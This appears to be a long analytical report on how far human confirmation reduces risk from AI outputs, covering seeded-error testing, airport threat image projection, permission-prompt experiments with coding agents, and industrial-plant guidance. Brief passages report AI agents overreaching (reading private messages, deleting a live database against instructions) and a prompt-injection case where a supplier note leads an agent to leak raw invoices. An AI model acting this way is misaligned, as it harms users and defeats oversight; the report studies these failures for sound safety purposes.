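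P(F) is the chance that the system fails. P(H | F, A) is the chance that a failure causes harm at automation level A, which runs from 0 to 1. E[S | H] is the average severity of that harm. They prove that P(H | F, A) equals the chance that a failed output takes effect, provided that harm occurs whenever a failed output takes effect and never otherwise. At a plant with no other safeguard, P(H | F, A) is q. With the shut-off in place, it is q × 0.1, because most wrong transfers no longer end in an accident.

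In an invented example, a lender handles 1,000 credit applications a month. Three per cent of decisions involve a failure, and each failure that takes effect costs $50,000. With little human oversight, 85 per cent of failures take effect, compared with 15 per cent under human review. Review therefore cuts the monthly loss from $1,275,000 to $225,000 and costs $100,000. But the 15 per cent is an assumption. If reviewers missed 80 per cent of failures, as the inexperienced mammogram readers did, the loss would be $1,200,000 and the review would cost more than it saved.

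The framework assumes that P(F) does not depend on A, so the model fails equally often however closely people supervise it. It does not assume that the person's errors are independent of the model's, because the middle term, the chance of harm given that the model has failed, already includes any dependence between the two. That term is wrong only if an analyst estimates it from a miss rate measured on other errors.

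Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that their assumption can fail. They discuss Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012, and suggest that heavy automation may have discouraged testing before launch. At the transfer line, relying on operators could also reduce testing, because engineers might expect them to catch the model's errors.

They also treat a better model and better oversight as separate investments, which is harder to accept. When a model improves and its errors become rarer, human checkers can miss a larger share of them. An analyst who kept the middle term fixed would overlook those extra misses.

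The framework is useful for organising a calculation, but it does not provide a value for q. Srivastava and Sah leave empirical validation to future work. Their estimate that Knight Capital's launch had a 98 per cent chance of failure comes from treating the actual loss as the expected loss, which a single incident cannot justify.

### Threat image projection

To measure q, testers can plant wrong recommendations and count how many take effect. Airports have long used such seeded errors in a system called threat image projection (TIP). The idea is older than airport screening, and *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces it to a 1964 discussion of people who monitored radar or inspected industrial products.

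Threat image projection (TIP) software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, usually for 1 to 4 per cent of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was a projection. If it was, the screener has to examine the bag again without the added image. The software records each projection as a hit or a miss. Under European rules, a screener whose hit rate is too low must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

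Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million threat image projections (TIP) shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the results with about 1,200 covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with higher TIP hit rates were more likely to find the real items, with the odds rising by nearly half for each standard deviation in hit rate.

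TIP is therefore useful for finding weak screeners, but it overstates how often they detect real items. The average TIP hit rate was close to 90 per cent for much of the study, which would suggest a factor of about 10. In the covert tests, screeners found 79 per cent of the items, a factor of only 4.8.

Airports also use TIP to keep screeners attentive, since it makes threats more common and gives screeners feedback they seldom get from real work. There is less evidence for this benefit. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study in which detection of projected threats fell after ten minutes when the workload was high, so TIP does not prevent attention from fading. Buser and colleagues did not compare screeners with and without TIP. Even with TIP, threats appear in only a few per cent of bags, a range in which experiments find the prevalence effect.

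TIP can also mislead screeners, who may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that a suspicious item in it is not a projection. Partly for this reason, Buser and colleagues advise airports to keep running covert tests as well.

### How many errors to plant

Suppose testers plant n errors and the operators stop all of them. If the true PFD were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a claim that the PFD is no higher than p with 95 per cent confidence, that chance must be no more than 5 per cent:

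(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a PFD of 0.1 this gives 28.4, so the testers need 29 errors. For 0.01 it gives 298.1, so they need 299. A test can also allow some misses if it is larger:

| PFD claimed | Factor | Errors needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 29 | 46 | 61 |
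| 0.01 | 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The testers must choose the number of errors and the number of permitted misses before they start. If they could keep adding errors until the operators passed, the confidence would be lower than 95 per cent.

Good operators can easily fail the smaller tests. Operators who let through 5 per cent of errors on average would stop all 29 errors only 23 per cent of the time. With 61 errors and two permitted misses, they would pass 41 per cent of the time. A company that expects its operators to be only slightly better than it claims therefore needs a much larger test or a more modest claim.

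An error counts as stopped only if the valve would have stayed shut. If testers count every operator who says that something looks wrong, they have measured m and still need a figure for u. The alarm drills by Bridges and colleagues have the same problem. Taken as one test, 98 drills without a failure would support a PFD of about 0.03, but only for what operators do after a card has told them about the alarm. Bridges and colleagues also limit the PFD for a human response in LOPA to 0.1, so under their rules even 299 tests without a failure would not justify a factor of 100.

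### Reasons a test can overstate the credit

Planting 29 errors among the transfer line's 1,000 yearly recommendations would make wrong ones about 30 times as common as usual. Operators would probably catch more of them simply because they were more common. When Evans and colleagues slipped cancers into routine mammogram reading, they added so few that cancers only roughly tripled, from 0.3 to 1 per cent of cases. By the same standard, the plant could add two errors a year, so a test with 29 would take about 15 years.

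The plant could avoid this problem by permanently seeding errors at the higher rate. Operators would then be tested under their normal working conditions, and the result would apply to real errors as long as operators could not tell them from seeded ones. The plant would lose the credit if it stopped seeding errors.

**Knowledge of being tested.** The radiologists knew they were being studied in the laboratory, but none reported recognising a planted case in their routine work. A hospital that used only their laboratory miss rate would claim a factor of 8.3 instead of 3.3. The rarity of cancers in routine work probably explains part of this gap.

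Organisations that test themselves may also get flattering results. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) hired a contractor to repeat its covert tests at 40 airports. According to GAO, the contractor's results indicated that TSA's own tests had probably overstated screeners' performance, and TSA was still looking for the cause. HSToday, a security news site, reports that GAO later told TSA to examine what might affect how covert and consistent its tests were. At the plant, the person who plants the errors should not be the manager whose claim depends on the result.

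Planted errors can also look wrong in ways that real ones do not. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 TIP images. The screeners judged that 34 per cent contained a visual flaw or an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65 per cent of images with loose items in a tray but only 8 per cent of those with a bag, so choosing backgrounds carefully would remove much of it. Screeners can also recognise images they have seen before. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, hit rates rose over the four years, but the data could not show whether screeners had become more skilled or just more familiar with the images.

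**Difficulty.** In the covert tests at the same airport, the odds of finding the hardest items were about an eighth of the odds of finding the easiest. A screener who found 90 per cent of the easiest items would therefore find only about half of the hardest. Testers can get almost any miss rate by choosing which items to plant.

Detection also depends on the kind of error. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several AI reviewing systems. Together the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. People may miss different kinds of errors, but testing a plant's operators only with false readings would not show whether they notice a missing one.

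The best way to avoid planting errors that are too easy to spot is to use errors the model itself has made. If the model makes one dangerous error in 1,000 recommendations, the engineers would have to run it on about 29,000 stored or simulated transfers to collect 29 such errors, and they would need to know the true state of the line for every transfer.

If five crews share 29 planted errors, each crew meets about six. A crew that misses 30 per cent of errors would still stop all six about 12 per cent of the time, so the result supports a claim about the crews' average but not about each crew. The average is enough for the accident calculation if each crew handles the same share of transfers in the test as in normal work. Supporting the claim for every crew separately would take 145 planted errors, 29 for each crew.

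Comparing individual screeners takes more data. In Buser and colleagues' early data, about 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. A reliability of 0.9, which they consider ideal for decisions about someone's job, required 357 projections per screener in the first half-year and 728 in the last, more than any screener had seen. The number rose because most screeners by then scored so highly that it was difficult to tell them apart.

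### Seeding live work without causing an accident

The plant should test operators with a stored dangerous case while the line is idle and the confirm button is disconnected from the valve, because a false "safe" on a line that really is dangerous would make the test itself a hazard. After the operator decides, the software would reveal the test, restore the live readings and require a fresh assessment before any real transfer. Evans and colleagues took similar precautions with the planted mammograms, giving them fictitious names and records and blocking them from official interpretation.

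The test also hides the real readings for a few minutes, so any real alarm has to end the test at once. If the disconnection failed, an operator who missed the planted error would open the valve. The seeding software therefore needs the same scrutiny as other safety equipment.

Stored readings also cannot test a check that requires the operator to walk to the drain valve, because the real valve will be closed whatever the screen shows. Technicians would have to isolate the line and open the valve. This is more expensive, but it tests the whole safeguard, including whether the operator has time to go and look.

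### What routine records can add

The transfer line already produces some evidence about real errors. An override that later proves right counts as a catch. A wrong "safe" that an operator confirms usually trips the shut-off, which records the failure. Suppose that over ten years the plant records eight correct overrides and two trips. Operators let through two of ten errors, or 20 per cent, but with so few cases the 95 per cent upper limit is about 51 per cent. Ten years of real errors would therefore support a factor of only about 2. These records are still valuable because they come from the model's own errors rather than staged ones.

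Decision times can show that the credit claimed for a human check is too high. If reading the gauges takes at least 40 seconds and operators confirm 30 per cent of recommendations within 10 seconds, they are probably not checking those recommendations. Unless they read the gauges beforehand, or errors are less common among the quick confirmations, they will miss at least 30 per cent of errors, and the risk reduction factor cannot exceed 3.3. Longer decision times do not prove that the claim is correct, because the operator may not have been looking at the gauges.

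The override rate is the easiest figure to misread. Each crew at the transfer line handles about 200 recommendations a year. A crew that caught every wrong "safe" and never refused a good recommendation would still override nothing in 82 per cent of years, and in those years its record would match that of a crew that never checked. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* says that an operator who never overrides a model with a known error rate is not reviewing it, which is too strong for a model that is rarely wrong. A low override rate does not show whether a crew is checking until the plant compares it with the catch rate on seeded errors. A high rate is no better as evidence if most of the overrides turn out to be mistaken.

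*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends recording what kind of human review each piece of AI-generated research or software received, how much AI helped with the review, and what defects people later found, including their severity and the time taken to find them. The transfer line could keep the same records for a random sample of confirmations, with an engineer reconstructing the true state of the line afterwards. Random selection matters because engineers who examined only accidents and overrides would miss wrong confirmations that happened to cause no harm.

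Missing records should not count in the operators' favour. GAO found that nearly 14 per cent of American airports had submitted no TIP results in 2013, partly because of software problems with new X-ray machines.

### When to test again

A test result applies to one model, one way of working and one group of people. The company should withdraw the credit, or at least repeat the test, after any of these events:

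- The supplier updates or retrains the model, or the plant starts sending it different data.
- Engineers change the screen, a gauge, the valve arrangement or the written procedure.
- The plant cuts staff, changes the shift pattern or replaces many of its operators.
- The shut-off trips after a confirmed "safe", or quick confirmations become more common.
- The model's error rate changes noticeably, even if nobody has changed the model.

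Gradual changes may not trigger any of these, so the plant also needs to retest at a fixed interval. American nuclear operators take a test on abnormal procedures every year, which seems a reasonable starting point.

After a model update, the engineers can run the new version on stored transfers, collect its errors and test the operators on them before the plant relies on it. But supporting a factor of 10 requires at least 29 new errors for each update. With monthly updates, operators would face 348 planted errors a year alongside 1,000 genuine recommendations. A plant that wants to keep the credit will probably have to accept updates much less often.

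## Can human confirmation remain a barrier for general-purpose AI outputs?

Testing the transfer-line operators with 29 planted errors makes sense because the model can be dangerously wrong in only one way, by reporting "safe" when the line is not. General-purpose AI, such as a large language model, can be wrong in many ways. Suppose the plant gives its operators an assistant that writes the whole transfer plan, including which valves to open, in what order, and how long to flush the line first. The plan might name the wrong valve, swap two steps, convert a volume incorrectly or leave out the flush. Engineers could list a hundred such mistakes and the assistant could still make one that is not on the list. A test with planted errors would therefore support a claim only about the kinds of error the testers had thought of.

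### Fluent text in large volumes

A bad plan from an inexperienced engineer is often muddled, which gives the operator a reason to distrust it. Operators lose this clue when a language model writes the plan, because language models write fluently whether or not they are right. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research showing that people tend to judge a text true if it is easy to process.

There may also be too much to read. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts. If reviewers properly read a share r of the outputs, and miss a share m of the errors in what they read, the overall miss probability is

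1 − r × (1 − m)

Suppose the assistant writes 30 documents a shift, each takes 10 minutes to check, and the operator has one hour to spare. Then r is 0.2, and even an operator who never overlooked anything would let 80 per cent of the errors through, a factor of 1.25. (The formula assumes that errors are as common in the documents the operator skips as in the ones they read.)

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper about policing, calls human review of general-purpose AI "incoherent" in its current form. With a narrow tool, the reviewer only has to decide whether the output makes sense in a wider context they know. General-purpose AI automates the analysis, so the reviewer has to repeat the work the system was supposed to save in order to verify the result.

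The argument that human confirmation cannot remain a barrier works only where checking an output takes about as much work as producing it. To find out whether a summary of a long case file has left something out, somebody has to read the file. But confirming that a proposed route through 40 valves avoids the one under repair is much quicker than finding the route.

### Omissions that leave nothing to check

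Omissions usually take the operator a lot of work to check, because the output does not show what is missing. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested how often language models leave out a danger that they are able to report. Each of 64 written scenarios described a chest scan with a lung nodule and a second, critical finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. Four models almost always mentioned the second finding when asked for all significant findings, but did so in only 8 to 53 per cent of cases when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, which is an ordinary request.

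The result depended heavily on the model. On a smaller set of 24 scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the critical finding at most 9 per cent of the time when Shin restricted the task, while Claude Opus 4.8 reported it 83 to 96 per cent of the time. GPT-5 never reported it, although only nine cases gave a usable comparison for the ordinary request. Larger models were not consistently better. Newer models may well differ, so a plant would have to test the one it uses.

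The omissions were also hard to suspect because, in the original scenarios, the two weakest models completed the requested nodule work-up about nine times in ten.

People can also miss what they are not looking for. Shin cites an experiment in which 83 per cent of radiologists searching chest scans for nodules failed to report a gorilla picture that researchers had added. If an operator asks the assistant only about the pressure in the line, the question can narrow both the answer and the operator's attention. The assistant and the operator are then likely to overlook the same open drain valve.

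### What people do at permission prompts

The largest measurements of people confirming open-ended outputs come from software agents. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, such as running commands on the user's computer, and may ask permission before each step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic sells the product and published the figures to explain why an automated check would replace most of the prompts, so it has an interest in how the check compares with human approval.

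The 97 per cent is weak evidence by itself, since most of the commands were probably safe. In a more informative experiment from the same article, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 refused the command, which is a miss probability of 86 per cent and a factor of about 1.2. An automated classifier, a model that judges each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, a factor of about 9.

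Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so differences between testers could explain some of the fall. At a 5 per cent refusal rate, the factor is 1.05.

If the testers refused about 3 per cent of harmless commands, the rate at which ordinary users refuse prompts, the signal detection formulas give a sensitivity of about 0.8 and a threshold of about 1.5. The testers would have been poor at telling dangerous commands from safe ones and very ready to accept commands. Even with a neutral threshold, they would have missed about 35 per cent of the dangerous commands.

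Careful users may do better than the testers, who had no project of their own to lose and saw nothing bad happen when they approved. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is also more cautious about the classifier. The classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 dangerous actions that the agent had actually attempted at Anthropic, so it would reduce such actions by a factor of about 6. The article calls switching to the classifier "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. The August article still advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves.

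Anthropic found that 25 per cent of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the approval prompts. In a sample of sessions that its safety system had flagged, serious unintended harm was more common with manual approval (6.3 per cent) than with the classifier (2.4 per cent). But users chose their own mode, so the two groups of sessions may have differed in other ways.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias varies with the task, the interface and accountability, so figures from coding should not be used directly in a plant's safety analysis. People without software backgrounds did better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Yan preregistered the main comparisons and asked 113 participants to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of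 which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

| Arrangement | Overreaching actions approved when asked |
| --- | --- |
| The person approves every action | 96 of 238 (40%) |
| A model handles routine actions and asks about the rest | 142 of 308 (46%) |
| The person writes rules first, and the system asks where a rule says "ask" | 133 of 199 (67%) |

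Not every approval was a mistake. In the first group, 88 per cent let the assistant telephone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, so the factor of 2.5 for that group probably makes people look somewhat worse than they were. But 35 per cent also let the assistant read private messages.

The second group's result is the most useful for a plant. The model referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, along with only three of the 11 actions that the task required. The participants then approved nearly half of the overreaching ones. If the system had blocked every action it referred, it would have stopped all the overreach and lost three useful actions. Where refusing is safe, as it is at the transfer line, the system should block actions the model flags as uncertain instead of asking a person to confirm them.

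### Prompts that do not show the effect

Reports from real use suggest that people also approve harmful actions because the prompt gives them too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents that lost, corrupted or leaked files, or had flaws that could let this happen. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt contained too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

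We cannot estimate a miss probability from these reports, because people rarely post about deletions that a prompt prevented. The reports do show that many users approved a command without being able to know its effect. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence from 18 interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners. Practitioners said they weighed an action's risk, scope and fit with the task, but they were often unsure what the agent was doing behind the scenes. Salerno and colleagues add that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so software should not treat it as a lasting preference.

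Plans are easier to judge than commands because a plan comes once, at the start, and describes the work in terms the user cares about. Users of Anthropic's agent reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. These rejections show that people engage with plans, but they do not measure how often people catch dangerous ones, since people reject plans for many reasons, including a preference for a different approach. Measuring that would need a separate test with deliberately dangerous plans, which Anthropic did not run.

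A plan also leaves out any steps the agent adds later, and a series of permitted steps can add up to something the user has forbidden. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an external auditor. Midway through the task, hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

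A plant could have the same problem. An assistant might ask to silence a level alarm for maintenance, then to move a technician to another job, and two hours later to start a transfer into the tank whose alarm is silent. An operator who judges each request on its own could reasonably approve all three.

Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about such requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays:

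| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Factor | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 1.8 | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 2.3 | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 3.1 | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 4.1 | 85.8% | 33 s |

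Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Arranging them around the consequence may have reduced unsafe approvals further, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 20 percentage points fewer to 4 points more. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the two fuller displays. Unsafe requests would also be far rarer in normal work, so these factors probably overstate the protection from human confirmation.

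The consequence display relies on a monitor that traces which data went into which file. Hossain and colleagues also let this monitor block actions without asking anyone. With one of the two agents they tested, unsafe effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks, while completed harmless tasks fell only from 104 to 100 out of 120. But the monitor needs complete records. When some were missing, it blocked so many actions that the agent completed only 77 per cent of its harmless tasks.

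### Reversible actions

If a user can undo an action, a bad approval does less harm. Zhong and colleagues found that 40 per cent of file incidents with a known outcome were unrecoverable. They built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, and takes a snapshot after each command. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents detected the damage and undid it themselves. In the other three, the changes stayed in the separate area, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and asked fewer questions.

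The person still makes a final decision, but now sees which files have changed instead of guessing from a command. They can still miss something in a long list of changes, and the design does not establish how often the check fails. It also cannot reverse some harms, such as a leaked password. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recounts a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database despite an explicit instruction not to change anything, but a snapshot saved the data.

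Physical plants offer fewer ways to restore an earlier state than software does. An operator can close a valve again but cannot unmix two liquids. The nearest equivalent to a software snapshot is to run the assistant's plan in a simulator first, which helps only with dangers that the simulator represents.

### Tests and proof checkers

A conventional program can check some outputs without human problems such as fatigue or being swayed by good prose. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposes deciding how to accept the output separately for each piece of engineering work. Some work suits a program that gives a definite pass or fail, and some suits a statistical test on many similar outputs. Other work needs an engineer's judgement or should not involve AI.

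Tan tried this on the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing. An AI system wrote the program that defined the part's geometry, and the result passed all 23 automatic checks. The later stress figures also looked good, but there was not enough evidence that the calculation had settled on a stable answer, so the workflow did not approve them and referred the question to an engineer. This is a sensible use of a person because the referral was rare and came with a specific doubt to resolve.

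Statistical tests are harder to maintain because their results, like those of tests with planted errors, are valid only while the model and its settings stay the same.

More fundamentally, a checker can only compare an output with a written specification. A program might confirm that a transfer plan never overfills a tank or opens two inlet valves together, then approve the plan even though it pumps acid into a tank of bleach, because nobody wrote a rule about incompatible liquids. Mathematical proof does not remove this problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* gives the example of seL4, an operating system core whose proof of correctness depends on the specification and on assumptions about the hardware and other software.

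### AI reviewers and their blind spots

When no conventional program can check an output, the obvious alternative to a person is another model. Shin gave a second model the original scan description and the incomplete report, and asked it to identify any missing critical finding. It restored the omitted finding in all 24 scenarios. It also raised three false alarms in 24 matching scenarios that had no second danger.

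By the formula for planted errors, 24 successes without a failure support a miss probability of no more than about 12 per cent, or a factor of 8.5. That is much better than a person could do with only the report to read. But the second model had the source material and an open question, and Shin did not test whether a doctor given both would do as well.

Models also make some of the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes a repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment in which coding agents wrote 48 versions of the same program. The versions often failed together, mostly where the specification was hard or ambiguous. A majority vote among three versions still cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In a second study with 12 models, a vote among five versions gave less than half the improvement that independent errors would have allowed.

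Using a checking model from a different supplier does not guarantee that its errors will be independent. Tan cites research on more than 350 language models that found substantially correlated errors, even between companies, and another study in which models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. A company that relies on one model to check another should therefore measure the pair's coincident-failure ratio, as it would with a human checker.

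Anthropic's experiment allows a rough version of that comparison for people and a classifier. The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers had refused six of those. Requiring both to approve would have cut the misses from 116 to 110, raising the factor from 9.1 to 9.6. If the testers' refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people tended to miss the same commands the classifier missed.

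### What a person still adds

Human confirmation adds most when the person has information that no automated checker has. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the dangerous action but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Only the user can say whether a request to tidy up a piece of work allows the agent to overwrite the shared history.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* draws a similar conclusion about software in general. It recognizes the value of other models, tests and proofs, but reserves three functions for people: deciding what the specification should require, taking responsibility for the result, and being able to stop the system from outside. An outside stop matters because someone who has tampered with a model may have defeated every check that relies on the same model. None of these functions requires a person to approve individual actions.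 When the system has to act quickly, the paper suggests that an accountable person define in advance a set of reversible actions it may take.

An experienced engineer at the plant is more useful deciding whether "safe" covers incompatible liquids than approving the day's thirtieth document. The engineer can take a week to decide and consult people who have worked on the line. They may still forget a hazard, and the paper concedes that the owner of a specification is not infallible. Such an omission is worse than a missed error in one plan, because it affects every automatic check based on the specification.

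People may be reluctant to do this work. In Yan's third group, participants could decide whole categories of action in advance by choosing "allow" or "never", but they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They postponed those decisions until a prompt appeared, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions. A company that wants a specification from its engineers will probably have to insist on definite rules.

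### Language models in physical plants

In December 2025, nine national cyber agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical processes. The agencies wrote that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because it may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information.

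The guidance describes predictive models as typical of systems close to the equipment and language models as typical of business systems, which may use data exported from the plant. It also recommends a failsafe that returns any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control. Staff should learn to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or their own senses.

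This does not quite settle whether a language model may advise an operator who then makes the decision. CISA and its partners list catching AI errors as one benefit of keeping a human in the loop. They also warn that operators who rely too much on AI can miss safety-critical information that the AI missed, and that false information can lead decision-makers to operate unsafely. They give no figure for how often people catch the errors, so a company cannot cite the guidance to support a risk-reduction factor.

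The test drawn earlier from TR 5469 is stricter. If the plant would miss its risk target with an operator who followed every recommendation, the language model is effectively making the safety decision, and the agencies' advice should apply to it.

In May 2026, CISA (2026) and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain issued separate guidance on AI agents. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that the guidance keeps human approval for high-impact actions. The experiments with permission prompts suggest that approval will work only if requests are infrequent and show the reviewer what will happen. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also asks organisations to consider lower-risk alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks, including dropping tasks of little value.

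### Which outputs a person can check

Human confirmation can remain a barrier for outputs that are easy to check. If the assistant outputs that the drain valve is closed, an operator can look at a separate indicator in seconds, and plant staff can measure how often operators get this check wrong. It makes little difference that a language model wrote the sentence. But a program or an interlock can also check these outputs, and it will not start skipping checks after many repetitions, as a person might. A person is the better choice mainly when the evidence is hard to connect to a computer.

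Other outputs take longer to check. Checking a full transfer plan against the piping drawings might take 30 minutes. For 1,000 plans a year, that is 500 hours, or 100 for each of the five crews, which they could fit in if management protected the time. If the assistant produced ten times as many plans, checking them properly would take 5,000 hours a year, or more than two full-time jobs. The plant would then have to limit the assistant's output to what people can review, because the factor could not exceed 2 if they fully checked only half of the plans.

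Even a thorough reader earns credit only for the kinds of error that tests have covered. Suppose a sample of the assistant's real mistakes shows that 80 per cent are of kinds the plant has tested, and that operators miss a tenth of those. With no credit for the rest, the miss probability is

(0.8 × 0.1) + (0.2 × 1) = 0.28

or a factor of 3.6. Better reading could not raise it above 5. To go further, the plant would have to test more kinds of error or narrow what the assistant may write, for example by making it fill in a form with fixed fields.

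Some outputs are impossible to check in the time available. The assistant might summarise 3,000 pages of maintenance records an hour before a transfer, or propose an unfamiliar sequence of valve movements while the pressure is rising. An operator can press "confirm" in both cases, but that confirmation has a risk reduction factor of 1, meaning it does not reduce the risk. In the first case, the plant should keep the valve shut until someone has had time to read the records. In the second, waiting is dangerous, so the plant should rely on an automatic shut-off or relief system that does not need the assistant's advice.
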